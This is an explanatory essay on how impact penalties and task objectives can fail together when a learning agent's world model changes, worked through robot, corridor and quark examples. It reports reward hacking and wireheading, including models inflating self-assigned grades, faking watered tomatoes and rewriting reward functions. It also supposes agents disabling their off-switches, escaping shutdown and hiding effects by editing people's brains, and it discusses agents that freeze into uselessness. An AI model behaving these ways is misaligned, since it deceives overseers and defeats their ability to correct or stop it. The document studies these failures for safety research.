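# When an AI's concepts change: how task objectives and impact penalties can fail together

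## Objectives, impact penalties and the world model they share

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective to discourage large side effects. An agent is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and its objective is the rule that scores how well it does. The penalty is a safeguard in case that rule is wrong. Researchers have proposed such penalties since the mid-2010s and tested them mostly in small simulated worlds, though a version for agents built on language models appeared in 2026. In most designs, the agent calculates the penalty using its own model of the world. Agents that learn also revise that model, which can change what the objective and the penalty refer to.

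### A robot, a cup and a vase

A household robot must fetch a cup from a shelf, and a vase of flowers stands on the shortest route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes nearly the same scene, in which a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path.

To plan, the robot predicts the results of its actions with a world model, an internal account of what exists in the room and how it behaves. In this example, the model contains a list of objects, each with a type (cup, vase, chair), a position and a condition (intact or broken), and rules such as "a vase that falls breaks". The ontology is the set of things, states and features in the model, which here are the types, positions and conditions. The robot's estimate that the cup is 90% likely to be on the left-hand shelf is not part of the ontology,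 because it is a probability attached to those things.

The objective might give 10 points for a cup in the owner's hand and subtract 1 for a detour. Strictly, it gives the 10 points when the model contains an object of type "cup" at the position "owner's hand". De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a goal defined over the states or objects in an agent's ontology may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that ontology.

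### Why designers add a penalty

The robot's objective contains no term for the vase. It is therefore misspecified, meaning that it rewards something other than what the designers wanted, which was the cup and an unbroken vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase would help protect the vase but not the electrical socket or the walls, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage.

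Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers usually get the task part roughly right, because it is what they were thinking about. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and a general penalty on change is a coarse substitute for it. Using this substitute assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to hurt than to help. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a more ambitious hope for the idea, that a very powerful AI with a careless goal such as "make paperclips" would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

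Another argument for the penalty is that it keeps early mistakes small enough to repair. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does, and fix their mistakes. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place does little harm, because the designers can redirect it, but if it wrecks expensive equipment on the way, the corrected reward comes too late to prevent the damage.

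In all of these arguments, the penalty's value comes from cases where the objective is wrong, so a penalty that works only when the objective is correct adds very little.

### The penalised objective

The usual form is a subtraction:

U(a) = V(a) − λ · I(a)

Here *a* is an action or plan, V is its task value, I is its impact, and λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how heavily impact counts. Other papers use nearly the same form with different letters, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's u − μR. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same subtraction for language-model agents, with I as the total change in a set of overseers' scores. They adjust λ during operation, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones.

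In an invented example, going round the vase has a task value of 9 and an impact of 1, because the robot nudges a chair. Going straight through has a task value of 10 and an impact of 6. Standing still has a value of 0 for both. With λ at 1, the formula gives 8 for going round and 4 for going through, so the robot goes round. If λ is below 0.2, the robot goes through and breaks the vase. If λ is above 9, it stands still. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how badly specified the reward might be.

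A penalty has three parts. The baseline is the situation the agent compares the results of its action to. The deviation measure turns the difference into a number. The predictive model forecasts both what the action would cause and what would have happened otherwise.

Much of the research on penalties has focused on choosing the baseline, because the obvious choices produce odd behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, simulated a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. An agent that compared the world with its starting state took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. A natural repair is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. But an agent with that baseline, rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, collects its reward and then puts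 the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Many later designs therefore compare each action with the null action, the "do nothing" option, at that same moment.

The deviation measure may count changed objects, states of the world the agent can no longer reach, or other goals it can no longer achieve. In each case, the result depends on how the agent describes its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as either constant or constantly changing.

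### One model under both terms

Write φ(s) for the model's description of a situation s, that is, the list of features it assigns. Let s₁ be the predicted situation after an action and s₀ the predicted situation after doing nothing. Then

V = v(φ(s₁)) and I = d(φ(s₁), φ(s₀)),

where v is the designers' scoring rule and d their deviation measure. Both rules take φ as input. If learning replaces φ with a different set of features, both receive inputs for which nobody wrote them, and one change can spoil the objective and the safeguard together. This is a shared failure: two safeguards, or here a goal and its safeguard, go wrong in the same situation because they depend on the same thing.

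The household robot's concepts can easily change in this way. After more training, its model no longer sorts objects into types. It describes each thing by material, shape and capacity, which lets it better predict what will spill or shatter. Some procedure now has to restate the old goal in these terms, and it replaces "cup" with the nearest equivalent, "small open ceramic vessel". The vase fits that description and is closer than the shelf, so the robot tips out the flowers and delivers the vase. The old penalty counted how many objects of each type were intact and in place after the action, and compared that with the count if the robot had done nothing. The new model has no types, so both counts are zero and the robot incurs no penalty. Under the old model, the penalty would still have applied to moving the vase, even if the robot's task rule had mistaken it for a cup.

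The example is invented, and a different restatement of "cup" would have spared the vase, but the conditions behind it are ordinary. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, an agent learns its world model in training; engineers do not write it by hand. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that initially knows which actions it can take but not what they do. It infers the types of object, the rules of change and the reward, and holds them all in one representation, partly as executable code. Lindner and colleagues warned that an advanced system might perform better by changing its own features, and that designers would then lose control over how fine-grained those features are.

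It is less certain how far this applies to language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) speculates that large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could reshape a model's internal representations around concepts that ordinary documents express poorly. It also raises the opposite possibility, that larger models develop more general concepts that are easier to match with human ones.

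One way to avoid this problem is to define the objective over the agent's raw inputs, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

### Ontology shift and distribution shift

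An ontology shift is a change in the things, states or features in an agent's world model. It differs from distribution shift, in which an agent meets situations unlike its training data, whether or not its concepts change.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate distribution shift with a cleaning robot that learned its habits in an office and now works on a factory floor, where the same habits may be dangerous. The robot may have every concept it needs, such as floor, machine, person and wet, and still misjudge what a wet mop does near a machine. Unfamiliar settings can also weaken a safeguard, even when no concept has changed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines penalties that keep an agent's behaviour close to that of a system trained to imitate a trusted demonstrator. In novel settings a well-calibrated imitator must be unsure what the demonstrator would do, so the penalty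 restrains the agent much less.

To illustrate ontology shift, de Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The region has not changed, but the goal now refers to entities that the model may not contain.

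A rough test for telling distribution shift from ontology shift is whether the old model could have described the situation, even if it would have judged it badly. The office robot could describe the factory, so it faces distribution shift, while the classical agent faces an ontology shift because it has no terms for a quantum state. More data and better beliefs are the natural remedy for distribution shift, but an ontology shift often happens because the agent's beliefs have improved. Both shifts can happen at once, if the robot learns new concepts in the factory.

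### Four ways a penalty can fail

For any example of a changed model, we can ask whether the objective still favours the same outcomes as before, whether the penalty still separates careful actions from reckless ones and, if it doesn't, how it fails. The penalty may fall to zero, saturate (sit near its maximum for every useful action), penalise the wrong thing, or stop the agent from acting at all. The table uses the robot example again, with the original goal of fetching the cup. λ is 1, and the task values are 0 for standing still, 9 for going round and 10 for going through. Only the penalty changes, and the figures are again invented.

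| State of the penalty | Impact: still / round / through | Net score: still / round / through | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0 / 1 / 6 | 0 / 8 / 4 | Goes round |
| Falls to zero | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 10 | Breaks the vase |
| Saturates at 8 | 0 / 8 / 8 | 0 / 1 / 2 | Breaks the vase |
| Points at disturbed dust | 0 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 9 | Breaks the vase |
| Stops the agent | 0 / 12 / 15 | 0 / −3 / −5 | Stands still |

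Published examples show each failure, or something very close to it, in agents whose concepts stay fixed, so finding one of these failures does not prove an ontology shift.

Turner and colleagues measure impact by the change in how well an agent could pursue a set of extra goals. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two time steps in which to disable its off-switch before a shutdown. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change almost nothing. With the paper's default discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with the shutdown itself would give 250. The basic version of their agent failed the corresponding test. Raising λ, the penalty's weight, has no effect when the penalty is exactly zero.

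Another measure penalises an agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty saturates, reaching its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In their test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and pushing it in either direction was irreversible, so the penalty gave the agent no reason to avoid jamming the box into a corner. If every useful action incurs the same maximum penalty, subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. The agent takes the one with the highest task value, or does nothing if λ times the maximum exceeds what that action would gain over standing still.

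**A penalty can measure the wrong thing.** Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that releases a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Because the penalty still varies from action to action, this failure could be harder to notice than a penalty stuck at zero or at its maximum.

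**Stopping the agent.** In most of the small worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer attain any of the extra goals. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal is therefore 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. Inaction can be dangerous, since a car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Designers are also tempted to lower λ until an idle agent moves, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take it from inaction to unsafe behaviour with no useful setting in between.

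### Research on penalties under changing models

Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency* and called the literature on how penalties respond to a changing world model "lacking". Later work has made more progress on objectives than on penalties. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines a linear translation between two ontologies. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) shows which parts of a utility function an agent can keep when its causal model gains a variable. The agent must add a term for the new variable and revise the terms for that variable's direct causes, but it can keep the rest. This result applies only when the model keeps its old variables, which is a milder change than losing "cup" and "vase".

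New impact penalties follow the established pattern. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares the value of acting with the value of doing nothing. The works that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites in its summary of research on side effects date from 2017 to 2020. No published experiment appears to measure an impact penalty before and after the agent's concepts change, so for now the evidence has to come from proofs, constructed examples and measurements on related systems.

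## A corridor with one more room than expected: carrying a goal and a penalty into a new model

De Blanc's 2011 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The goal refers to a cell in the old model, so the agent has to work out what that cell corresponds to in the new one. The paper deals only with goals, but its method works equally well for a penalty.

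### The corridor as a finite-state model

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the model enters a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading whose probability depends only on the new state.

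The hidden states are the corridor's cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, or neither. The two middle cells of the old corridor therefore look the same to the agent, as do the three middle cells of the new one.

A few tables of probabilities describe each model completely. For each action x, the table Tˣ gives the chance of going from any cell to any other. The table A gives the chance of each sensor reading in each cell. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 marks the new one. De Blanc assumes that the actions and sensor readings stay the same when the model changes, because they belong to the agent's body.

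The goal is a list of four utilities, one per cell, (0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent now needs a list of five. The intuitive choice is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), with the 1 at the new right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. He considers any other answer counterintuitive.

### Two translation maps and a test for them

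A translation map assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. De Blanc calls this map φ, which is unrelated to the feature description φ(s) in the previous section. The agent values a new cell by averaging the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities φ gives for that cell. De Blanc also defines a map from old cells to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

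The maps should depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should pair their states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so.

De Blanc chooses the maps by testing how well each model can simulate the other. The map φ translates a cell in the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates the prediction back. The translated prediction should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the new model simulates the old one, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings after translation.

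The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to each outcome. It is zero when the two agree, grows as Q gives less probability to things that P expects, and becomes infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc treats each model's own tables as true and the translated versions as approximations, and adds up the divergences for every starting cell. The best maps minimise

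Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, so the tables' dimensions do not match. The version here follows the paper's prose.

### What the search found

De Blanc looked for the minimum by hill climbing, a method that starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere, and it did find several of these. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

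| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new cell maps to the old cells. The end cells and the cells next to them map to their old counterparts, and the new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. Averaging the old utilities with these weights gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still heads for the right end.

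The sensor terms are why φ matches the end cells so clearly. In new cell 5 the sensor always reads "right end", and old cell 4 is the only old cell with that reading. If φ gave old cell 4 a probability of only w, the mismatch would be −log w, which is zero only when w is 1. New cell 3 reads "neither", as do old cells 2 and 3, so any split between those two fits the sensor term equally well. Movement does not settle the split either, because new cell 3 is two steps from both ends and no old cell is two steps from both.

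The reverse map is less sharp. It sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.270. The divergence requires some of this spread, because if no old cell ever translated to new cell 3, the translated model would rule out visits to a cell the agent can reach, and the score would be infinite.

De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this holds much less well in the middle of the corridor than at the ends. By his figures, translating a position in new cell 3 into the old model and back gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.276, compared with 0.360 for cell 2 and 0.355 for cell 4. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 is certain to arrive in cell 4, but multiplying out the published maps gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36,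 compared with 0.50 for cell 5.

### Adding a penalty to the corridor

The following examples apply de Blanc's φ to penalties, which he did not consider. The goals and numbers are invented. The arithmetic is simple because a quantity that is 1 in old cell *i* and 0 elsewhere becomes row *i* of the table.

Suppose a vase stands in old cell 2 and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 each time it enters that cell. In the new model, the penalties for entering cells 1 to 5 are (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). If the vase turns out to be in new cell 3, the designers would need to roughly double λ, the penalty's weight, to deter the agent as strongly as before. A penalty that compares an action with doing nothing changes too, because it is the difference between two of these values. Stepping from new cell 3 into new cell 2 instead of staying put now adds 1 − 0.503 = 0.497, whereas stepping from old cell 3 into old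 cell 2 added 1.

The goal of reaching the right end is unaffected here, but the safeguard partly fails. The blurred penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the right end is worth 10 points, λ is 8, and the agent starts at the left end. In the old model it passes through cell 2 once, for a net score of 10 − 8 = 2, so it makes the trip. In the new model it incurs the penalty in cells 2 and 3, about 12 points in total, so the trip scores about −2 and the agent stays at the left end. This happens because every column of φ adds up to 1. The columns for the five new cells therefore total 5, spread over four old quantities, so some of those quantities must apply more widely than before.

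With the goal moved to old cell 3, where there is a workbench, and the vase still in old cell 2, the goal becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) in the new model. The goal and the penalty are then both imprecise in new cell 3. If the workbench is worth 2 points and λ is 1, that cell scores 2 × 0.496 − 0.503, or about 0.49. Even if the vase is there, the agent would prefer that cell to the empty left end, which scores 0. In the old model, the vase's cell scored −1. The two terms fail together because the objective gives partial credit for the wrong cell and the penalty doesn't cancel it. The failure is mild because new cell 4 still scores 2 and remains the agent's first choice.

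A penalty on standing at the left end, by contrast, would survive intact alongside either goal. With the workbench goal, the objective would be blurred but the penalty would still work, which is the situation designers add penalties for.

All these pairs share one model and one translation map, but only one pair fails jointly, so sharing a model does not force the objective and the penalty to fail together. Whether each one fails depends on whether it is defined on something the agent's senses still pick out in the new model. In the corridor, movement also helps identify the ends, because only there can a step leave the agent where it was. The middle cells have no sensor reading of their own, so anything defined on them is at risk.

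### Limits and criticisms of the method

The corridor is one constructed example that uses a numerical search, and de Blanc presents it as an invitation to further work. He calls his method ad hoc, restricts it to one class of models, and says the computation becomes intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous. He also does not show that the best map is unique, which matters for a safeguard if different runs of the search can assign the penalty differently.

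He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that came from that faith.

Soon after the paper appeared, one commenter in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* objected that the problem involved so many hard philosophical questions that searching for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution counts as the true one. The choice affects a penalty because this measure weighs so heavily against ruling out possibilities that it favours maps that spread their probability, and this spreading blurred the penalty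 on cell 2.

A later criticism is that the agent should not need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model usually shows how the old one fits into it. Special relativity, for example, came with both an upper limit on velocities and a rule for combining them. This seems right for many cases, and such evidence would help the corridor agent. If the agent discovered the extra cell by walking past the vase and counting one more step than expected, it would know which side of the vase the new cell was on. De Blanc's test uses only the structure of the two models, not the agent's memory of how it found the cell.

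The same critic worried that utilities would rise in coarse steps. Suppose a line of ten positions, each with a different utility, turns out to have a hundred. If every block of ten new positions maps to one old position, all ten in the last block score 9, and the agent has no reason to go all the way to the end. φ can partly avoid this because it can assign each new position probabilities over the old ones. In the corridor, the old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4, which rise fairly smoothly. This smoothing suits a goal such as "as far right as possible", but not a penalty that should apply to exactly one cell.

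### Goals defined over the senses

If quantities identified through the senses survive a change of model, designers could define everything over sensor readings, or percepts, which need no translation. De Blanc points to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which has unlimited computing power and always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) widened the range of goals that such an agent can have. They assign a utility to the whole history of actions and percepts, and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function of this kind.

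An agent rewarded for its percepts may find it easier to change them than to change the world. The reference article *ontology identification* uses the example of an AI, AIXI, with the goal of making diamonds. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. The designers could reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds, but then it might build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures.

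Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses an abstract version of this problem that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had called the delusion box. The box lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The agent gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step if it uses the box and averages less than 1 otherwise. Once the agent is sure enough that the box exists, it expects more reward from using it.

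Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result of this type. Suppose that reward depends only on observations and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that some manipulating action is always available and always yields 1, while honest work yields at most r < 1. Always manipulating is then worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and nothing can be worth more. Taking one honest step first is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − r, so manipulation is better for every γ.

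This argument also applies to a penalised objective if the agent calculates both terms from its observations. A household robot could show its camera a picture in which the owner is holding the cup and the rest of the room is undisturbed. The task term would then be at its maximum and the penalty at zero, whatever had happened to the vase. Defining both terms over observations therefore protects them from ontology shift, but they can still fail together if the agent manipulates its sensor input.

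Africa and Ting tested for this weakness by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When the grade a model gave itself was also its reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, both figures were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy varied by task, from about 0.92 for summaries to only 0.20 for judging whether film reviews were positive. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

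In that experiment the researchers gave the models control of their reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models that had to find a way to manipulate the reward themselves. In one of the simulated worlds, an agent can water tomatoes or use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it observed and 3.41 on a hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not tell the models what the task was, so it is harder to interpret the low hidden scores as deliberate cheating.

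*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published studies, rates the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible". In one study it covers, language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of cases. Retraining did not remove the behaviour entirely. According to the review, such a training sequence is artificial and may not arise naturally. The incentive to manipulate percepts has been proved under stated assumptions, but the measured behaviour varies widely with the set-up. In contrast to the rare rewriting of reward functions, Llama's grades for its own summaries came close to the maximum once they counted as reward.

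Hibbard's own remedy for self-delusion was to define utility over the world model the agent learns, so that the agent would gain nothing by fooling its sensors. Nobody knows that model in advance, so the designers would supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, for the agent to match to structures in the model. He acknowledged that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. His remedy therefore brings back the matching problem that percept-based goals had avoided.

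### An agent that never gives up its ontology

Another objection is that the corridor agent's crisis should never arise. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a prior that assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a fixed set, and learning only moves probability among those hypotheses. If the designers write the prior and the utility function in the same concepts, no evidence can remove those concepts, so the goal always has a meaning.

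Suppose a corridor agent's hypotheses all have four cells. It notices that crossing takes one step more than it should, and concludes that its steps sometimes fail. "The right end" keeps its meaning, and the penalty still refers to old cell 2. But when the agent is in the middle of the five cells, it cannot tell whether its last step succeeded, so it gives some probability to being in cell 2 and some to being in cell 3. The expected penalty is again a fraction of the full amount, now because the agent is unsure where it is rather than because its concepts are blurred.

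A richer prior could include five-cell corridors from the start, but the designers would then need utilities for those as well. De Blanc had this use in mind. A programmer would specify the goal in one understandable model, and a procedure would translate it to all the others before anyone switched on the agent.

*Ontology identification* imagines an agent, AIXI-atomic, that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to maximise diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the agent's simplest explanation is that a giant computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. The goal is still well defined, but it no longer concerns the diamonds the designers wanted. An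 impact penalty written in the same terms would likewise measure changes to the imagined outer universe, and might not register what the agent did to the real one.

The objection also applies more to idealised agents than to practical ones. An agent with limited computing power would model an aeroplane's wings as wings, and would model atoms only for chemistry. According to *ontology identification*, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and its designers would face the translation problem then.

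## Penalties on moved atoms: what happens when the agent learns new physics

The corridor agent kept a blurred version of its penalty, but an agent that learns better physics could end up with a penalty that is always zero, or one that is equally large for every useful action. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes both failures in *Low impact*, an article in Arbital, his online encyclopedia of AI alignment. He considers a very capable AI that is given limited tasks, such as curing cancer or painting all cars pink, and should complete them with as few other effects as possible. His cases are thought experiments and aren't supported by simulations or proofs.

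### No atoms, or too many effects

One candidate penalty adds up the movement of atoms:

I(a) = Σᵢ E|xᵢ − mᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the position of atom *i* after action *a*, E is the average over the agent's predictions, and mᵢ is the atom's average predicted position if the agent does nothing. The sum covers every atom in the agent's model. Yudkowsky points out that it becomes zero once the agent concludes that the world contains only quarks, because the model then contains no atoms.

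The penalty is zero only if the program looks for atoms among the model's basic entities, finds none, and has no rule for building them out of quarks. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a post about how people judge impact, objected that concepts don't become meaningless when an ontology changes: "they just get translated". People who learn about quarks do keep using the word "atom", and a penalty that defined atoms in terms of quarks would keep working. Designers can write that definition today, but they can't write one for physics that nobody has discovered.

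Another candidate penalty counts the variables that an action affects. Early in its development, an agent's model might predict that moving a chair affects the chair, the floor and little else. In real physics, every action affects everything it has time to reach. Even twitching a thumb has gravitational effects that eventually move atoms on the far side of the galaxy. An agent that learns this gives every action the same maximum count, so the penalty saturates.

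The table below uses hypothetical numbers to show the effect of each failure. It reuses the household robot's task values: 9 for the careful action, 10 for the reckless one, and 0 for the null action, which has no impact. The last column gives the values of λ, the penalty's weight, at which the agent would choose the careful action.

| What the penalty reads | Impact: careful / reckless | Net score at λ = 1 | Choice at λ = 1 | λ for a careful choice |
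|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 1 / 6 | 8 / 4 | Careful | 0.2 to 9 |
| Zero for everything | 0 / 0 | 9 / 10 | Reckless | None |
| 7 for both useful actions | 7 / 7 | 2 / 3 | Reckless | None |
| 20 for both useful actions | 20 / 20 | −11 / −10 | Does nothing | None |

In the last three rows, the reckless action beats the careful one by exactly 1 point at every λ. The agent in the bottom row stops only because the penalty of 20 is more than any action is worth and the null action has no penalty. The null action has no penalty if the designers compare each action with doing nothing. If they count affected variables instead, doing nothing affects every variable too, so all three actions lose the same amount and the agent is reckless however large that amount is.

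The task values are the same in every row, which is realistic for a task such as painting cars, since discovering quarks doesn't change what a car is. It is also dangerous, because the objective still ranks the reckless action first and the penalty no longer counteracts this.

Suppose instead that the task is to make diamonds, defined as before in terms of carbon atoms. With no atoms in the model, both the task value and the penalty fall to zero. Every action then scores 0, so an agent that breaks ties by doing nothing will not act. This makes the agent useless rather than reckless, as it would be if only the penalty had failed.

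### Lowering the weight on a saturated penalty

The idle agent in the bottom row seems to have failed safely, but Yudkowsky questioned whether such an agent is safe. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, he argued that it would always take the null action but could still pursue its other goals through whatever that action leaves open, such as the exact timing of its display.

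A more ordinary danger is that the operators lower λ to get useful work. When λ is below 0.5, the reckless action scores more than zero and the agent takes it. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that operators who lowered λ step by step might skip over the safe range, but when the penalty is fully saturated, no safe range exists.

An idle agent may have a milder problem. A carbon-12 atom contains 36 quarks, three in each of its 12 protons and neutrons. If the agent moves only carbon and now counts quarks instead of atoms, the original impacts of 1 and 6 become 36 and 216. At λ = 1 the agent stops, just as it did when both impacts were measured as 20, so operators who see only an idle machine can't tell which problem they have. But here the careful action is best for any λ between about 0.006 and 0.25, so gradually lowering λ gets the agent to take the careful action again.

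A penalty can also become useless without saturating completely. Suppose every useful action disturbs the air, adding 44 to both impacts, so that the careful action's impact becomes 45 and the reckless action's becomes 50. The difference is still 5 points, but the careful range is now empty, because any λ high enough to rule out the reckless action leaves the careful one worth no more than doing nothing.

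Experiments confirm that impact penalties reduce performance even when they work. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports tests in which agents created or removed patterns in a simulated world, with ten runs on each of 100 levels per task. Adding a penalty during training almost always lowered the agents' performance, and no single penalty weight was clearly best.

Automatic tuning doesn't remove the danger. The rule that Overman and Bayati use to adjust λ is

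λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the loss just observed, α is the average loss the operators will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. An idle agent causes no losses, so its λ keeps falling. We can apply the rule to the bottom row of the table, with η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, settings from one of their experiments. The weight falls by 0.005 per step, and after about 100 idle steps the agent takes the reckless action. If that causes a loss of 1, λ rises by 0.095, and the agent stays idle for 19 steps before being reckless again. The loss rate settles at the tolerated 5%, but everything useful that the agent does is reckless.

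Even that guarantee no longer holds when the penalty is stuck at zero, because Overman and Bayati's proof requires every action other than the baseline to have a penalty above zero. They also warn that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run rate.

### Why the failure might come after testing

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky worries about a penalty that works during testing and fails later, since tests would expose one that never worked. An AI less capable than people may have a model with few causal links, so its penalty separates careful plans from reckless ones. As it becomes more capable, it learns that everything affects everything, and the penalty becomes about the same for every plan. The same growth in capability gives it new options, some far more damaging than any it had during testing, and may make it too intelligent for anyone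 to shut down.

He lists other changes that could happen at the same time. The AI might begin to consider very unlikely scenarios with enormous impacts. A one-in-a-million chance of an impact of a billion, for instance, adds 1,000 to the expected penalty and outweighs everything else. The AI might also discover new ways to cancel its measured effects, such as editing people's brains so they don't notice what it has changed.

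Arbital's *Context disaster* gives the general form of the argument. Draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from another. Testing a weak AI and then using a strong one is like drawing from two different barrels. The article concedes that some properties may still carry over from the weak AI to the strong one, so the argument needs a specific reason to expect that a given property won't. Yudkowsky offers the saturating penalty as an example.

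Parts of that example are well supported. Every act has some physical effect on everything within reach, and in most published designs the agent calculates the penalty with its own model. But the example also assumes that an agent which knows this physics will plan with it. The agent could know that its movements disturb distant atoms and still leave those atoms out of its model of a kitchen. A comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* makes a similar point, that a useful agent gives no weight to the air it displaces because the air doesn't affect its utility. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that models only what matters to its objective may also leave out things the penalty should protect, such as the vase.

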